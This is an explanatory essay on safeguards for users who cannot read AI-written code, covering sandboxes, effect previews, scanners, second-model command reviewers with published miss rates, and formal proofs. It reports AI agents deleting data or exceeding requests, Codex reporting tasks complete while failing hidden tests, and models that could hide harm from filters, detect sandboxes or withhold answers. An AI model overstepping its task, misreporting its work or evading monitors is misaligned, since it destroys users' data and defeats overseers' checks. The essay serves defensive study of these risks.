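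Studies of exposed data have better denominators. Crissy Field found readable email addresses on about 21% of the Lovable projects that used Supabase, or just under 5% of all 159,041 projects it collected. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) describes a scan by the Israeli company RedAccess of about 380,000 publicly accessible items, many of them apps from AI building tools. About 5,000 of the items, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company information. The two scans counted different things in different collections, so 1.3% and 21% don't conflict. Both scans measured exposure, not how often strangers copied the data or what harm resulted. Neither has a matching scan of small apps written by hand for comparison.

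The published stories don't show how often agents delete the wrong things, because people write about lost databases but not about clean-ups that went well. Baude's story made the news even though he recovered his files. People also deleted the wrong things before AI. One reader asked Grigorev whether he had written a blog post when he "accidentally" ran `sudo rm -rf *` on a production server.

AI companies have some of the missing data. @IT reports that Anthropic looked for harmful operations that users hadn't asked for and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 6.3% when users approved commands by hand and 2.4% with automatic checks. It is unclear what these are percentages of, but all sessions seems unlikely, because losses that common would not make the news.

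The evidence puts a rough upper limit on large public losses. If one in every thousand of GitHub's 1.1 million projects had suffered a loss like Moonwell's, there would have been about 1,100 such losses, totaling around $2 billion, and they would have been noticed. This reasoning doesn't apply to stolen data, because a thief who copies customer records from a badly configured app may leave no sign.

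Cloud providers could measure some of the harm that hasn't been traced. AWS knows how many customers ask it to restore a deleted database, and it could ask each of them whether an AI agent ran the command that deleted it.

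## What can protect a user who does not read the code?

Dropbox's copies saved the law professor's notes even though he hadn't read any of the commands. Other safeguards limit what code can reach, show its effects before it runs, check it automatically or prove that it has certain properties.

### Limiting what the code can reach

A sandbox limits what code can do without anyone having to judge the code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in one by default. It may read files, change files in a folder the user has chosen and run commands there, but it must ask before doing anything else, such as using the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within these limits.

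Least privilege can also apply to the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a policy could have stopped the script from sending a man's wallet key to a scam service, if he didn't approve the address.

A sandbox can't prevent damage inside its own limits. If the website owner lets an agent change anything in `~/work`, the agent can still delete `~/work/site` by mistake. Some jobs also need dangerous access. For example, Terraform can't manage servers without keys to the cloud account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

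Users often loosen the limits to avoid this work. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of people at OpenAI let every command starting with `python` run outside the sandbox. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

### Seeing or undoing the effects

A preview can show what code would do in terms a non-programmer can judge. The shop owner can't read `find` options, but he would recognise `payments.log` in a list of files to delete. He would learn less from a Terraform plan containing `0.0.0.0/0`.

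Many commands have no preview, but a tool can run them in a sandbox first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built one called Caper, which works like this:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys.
3. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, then allows or blocks the command.
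4. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

This can catch problems that aren't visible in the command. A project file defines what "clean" means, so `make clean && make` can delete files that the computer can regenerate in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have. They paired each task with a version that used a harmless tool. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper, which blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. When the same model predicted the effects instead of observing them, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. The researchers designed these tasks around hidden effects, which suits Caper,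 but it also reduced the rate of harm from 19.7% to 6.7% on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks.

Restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left the computer, so Caper's sandbox has no internet access. A program might also behave differently the next time it runs, or detect the sandbox and delay any harmful action until it runs outside it.

Showing the effects to the agent that caused them works less well. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, gives the agent a summary after each command and lets it undo the changes. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. YoloFS is designed to have a person review the changes at the end, so a careful user might have caught some of the harmful ones.

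Backups help only if the code can't delete them too, as it did in Grigorev's case. They also can't undo a password leak or a cryptocurrency payment.

### Scanning for known mistakes

A static scanner finds mistakes that somebody has written a rule for. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that accidentally included about 512,000 lines of its source code. The program worked, but a packaging setting had not excluded the file containing the source code.

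Xie (2026) argues in *VibeGuard* that existing scanners miss such errors because they check code and not the finished package. The VibeGuard scanner examines what a developer is about to publish and can block it if it contains problems such as private keys or source code. It found every kind of problem planted in seven test projects, with two false alarms, and passed an eighth project that had no planted problems. Xie created both the scanner and the projects, so real software will probably be harder to check. VibeGuard would also miss a website showing one customer's record to another, because it doesn't look for flaws that appear only when the program runs.

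Tests written by the agent can also mislead. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that in 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported a task complete, with its own tests passing, although its code failed more than half of the researcher's hidden tests.

### Letting a second model approve commands

AI companies now offer a second model that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly like this:

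1. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands, a model makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, it considers the case again at greater length.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

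The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't win its approval with a plausible explanation, as Claude won Grigorev's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex has a similar reviewer that handles only requests to leave the sandbox.

The developers have published these error rates. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

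| Reviewer | What it had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Human testers, August 2026 | The same commands | 86.4% |

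To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

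This result is much better evidence of careless approval than a high approval rate, because an attentive reader should have refused. But the testers weren't protecting their own files. People working on their own projects would probably do better, though the study doesn't show by how much. Anthropic also published the result while making auto mode the default.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than careful manual approval, but someone who can't read the commands can't review them carefully. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates are so high because they cover only sessions its safety systems had already flagged.

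Ambiguous requests seem to be much harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse, such as cleaning up a project's old branches. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the request, or 81%. The exact figure is uncertain because a model did most of the judging, with human checks. The shop owner's request to remove old logs is similarly vague.

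Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It also isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

A model can review both commands and code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue for having models review code because AI systems write more of it than people can check thoroughly. Agents often, but not always, recognise flaws in code they have just written.

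### Code that arrives with a proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger:

1. The computer's owner sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
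3. The owner's computer works out, from the program itself, a logical statement that must be true if the program is safe.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.
5. The program runs without further safety checks.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Necula and his colleague Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, and the checks took milliseconds. If somebody tampers with the program, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker can reject a safe program that arrives without a proof.

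The owner still has to trust the checker and choose the right policy. Necula's policies mainly covered things like memory access, so a program could pass the check and still do nothing useful.

The method suits AI systems because it works regardless of who wrote the program or why. Until recently, the obstacle was that experts needed a long time to write the proofs. In 2025 Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and has to write both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the benchmark's specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, out of 12,504 across the three languages. Dafny finds many of the proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the gap, but the problems also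 differed between languages.

Progress has been fast. On an older Dafny test, where the program already exists and the model only has to help prove it, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks from 2025, the best of the models first tested proved under 4% with one attempt at each. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematical proof, later reported about 97% with its own system. Most of these problems are small and self-contained, unlike a whole web application.

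Verina also tested whether models could write the specifications, and the best model got them right only about half the time. This is a serious weakness because a user who can't read code probably can't read a formal specification either.

### Proofs about access policies

Automated proof is already in everyday use for cloud access policies. In 2018 engineers at Amazon Web Services described Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a request that the policy allows but shouldn't. If none exists, the solver proves that the policy allows no such request. By 2022 Amazon reported about a billion of these queries a day. This is possible because access policies have no loops and are much simpler than general programs.

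For the shop's website, a solver could check an assistant's policy against the rule that the website may only read product photos. The broad policy would fail, and so would the `arn:aws:s3:::*` version that a scanner can miss. But the solver couldn't detect an invoice saved in the photo bucket by mistake.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the bookkeeper wants proof that her script renames invoices correctly. Let F be the files before it runs and G the files afterwards. A first specification might be:

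- Every file in G has a name that starts with a valid date.

A script that deletes all 4,000 invoices satisfies this, because G is then empty and no file breaks the rule. So she adds a second condition:

- G contains the same documents as F, each exactly once.

The script can no longer delete anything, but it could date every invoice 1 January 2000. A third condition prevents that:

- For every invoice x in G, date in name(x) = read(x), where read(x) takes the date printed on the invoice and treats the first number as the day.

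An AI system could now write a script and prove that it meets all three conditions for every possible set of invoices, which testing could not show. But the proof can be correct even when the script gives a file the wrong date. One supplier writes the month first and prints 3 April 2026 as 04/03/2026. The function read(x) returns 4 March, so the script names the file `2026-03-04`.

The bookkeeper wanted the date the supplier meant, but the specification only gave a rule for reading numbers. She could add a rule for each supplier only if she knew they wrote dates differently. She might find the mistake sooner by looking at ten renamed invoices than by studying the proof.

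### One system writes and another proves

In March 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich, Microsoft Research, Georgetown University and the University of Washington proposed dividing the work between two AI systems. A "creative" system writes a program in answer to a request. A "boring" system must then prove that running the program will obey a written set of rules, called a constitution. The program can run only if the proof succeeds, and otherwise the user gets nothing.

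The paper defines the goal as an answer that is both harmless and helpful. Its main theorem states that if each system does its part reliably, even under attack, then the combined system also meets the whole goal reliably under attack. Developers could therefore work on the two parts separately. But the theorem assumes that the boring system is reliable, and building a reliable one is the hard part.

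Protecting a user who does not read the code may be very hard. In 2025 Ball, Gluch and colleagues showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can hide harmful content in its output so that no efficient filter can detect it. The March paper acknowledges that the boring system may have to be about as complex as the creative one. Requiring a proof helps because the boring system can reject whatever it can't prove acceptable, without having to find the hidden harm. The creative system therefore has to write code with enough structure and documentation to make a proof possible.

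The researchers also admit that φ can't be turned into a program, and that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful, or compute whether it is harmful in every context. For example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and the system writes a program that fetches them and asks a model to summarise them. A proof might show that the program sends the emails to nobody else, but no formula defines a good summary. The boring system would therefore prove that a program follows the written rules, and people would have to hope that the rules cover the harms they care about.

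### Asking an untrusted system for code

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer (2024) proposes a way to get a safe answer from a powerful system that may have its own aims. He assumes that the user can test whether an answer is good enough, and that answers chosen to serve a hidden aim are rare among those that pass.

Suppose a trillion possible programs would pass the user's test, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The user picks a random hash function, which assigns each program a number from 1 to 1,000,000, and accepts only programs with the number 1. On average, about a million programs remain. The chance that any of the 1,000 dangerous ones is among them is at most 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. The system has to find a program that passes the test and has the number 1, and the user can easily check both.

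In general, suppose there are S acceptable programs, D of which are dangerous, and m possible numbers. The chance that a dangerous program remains is at most D/m, and the chance that no program remains is at most m/S. The method works if m is much larger than D and much smaller than S.

Code makes D harder to estimate. A ten-character comment has about 10¹⁸ versions if each character can take 64 values, so a system could keep one dangerous program and change the comment until the hash gave the program the number 1. The user would have to remove comments and standardise names and layout before applying the hash, or choose a far larger m.

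Fischer doesn't know how to choose m in practice, though he expects a wide range of values to work. If the system returns nothing, the user will be tempted to loosen the condition, and a deceptive system could withhold answers until a dangerous one qualifies. To guard against this, he suggests comparing several systems. He limits the proposal to goals that aren't too ambitious.

The random condition does not make ordinary mistakes less likely. If 30% of the programs that pass the user's test leak customer records, about 30% of those that also meet the random condition will leak them. The proposal is therefore more relevant to the oracle debate than to the bookkeeper's script.

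### What can't these safeguards replace?

Karnofsky's driver understood the route, had time to notice a problem and could refuse to follow it. A sandbox partly substitutes for the ability to refuse, because it blocks actions outside its limits without anyone having to understand them. Previews give the user time to notice a problem before the code takes effect, and backups help the user recover afterwards. Scanners and proof checkers partly make up for the user not understanding the code, but only for rules that somebody has written down. Fischer's random condition reduces how suspicious an oracle's supervisor needs to be. A second model comes closest to a human reader, since it can compare a command with the request and reject it.

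None of these protections can reliably account for the shop owner's reason for keeping `payments.log`. A sandbox would allow the deletion because the agent is supposed to clean that folder. A proof could show that the command removes only `.log` files older than 30 days, but `payments.log` is one of them. A second model might flag the file as important because of its name, but only the owner knows that he still needs it.

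He could supply that knowledge without reading any code if the tool described its plan in terms he understood. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people use their judgement more when they can follow what they are approving, though it doesn't show that they reject the right plans.
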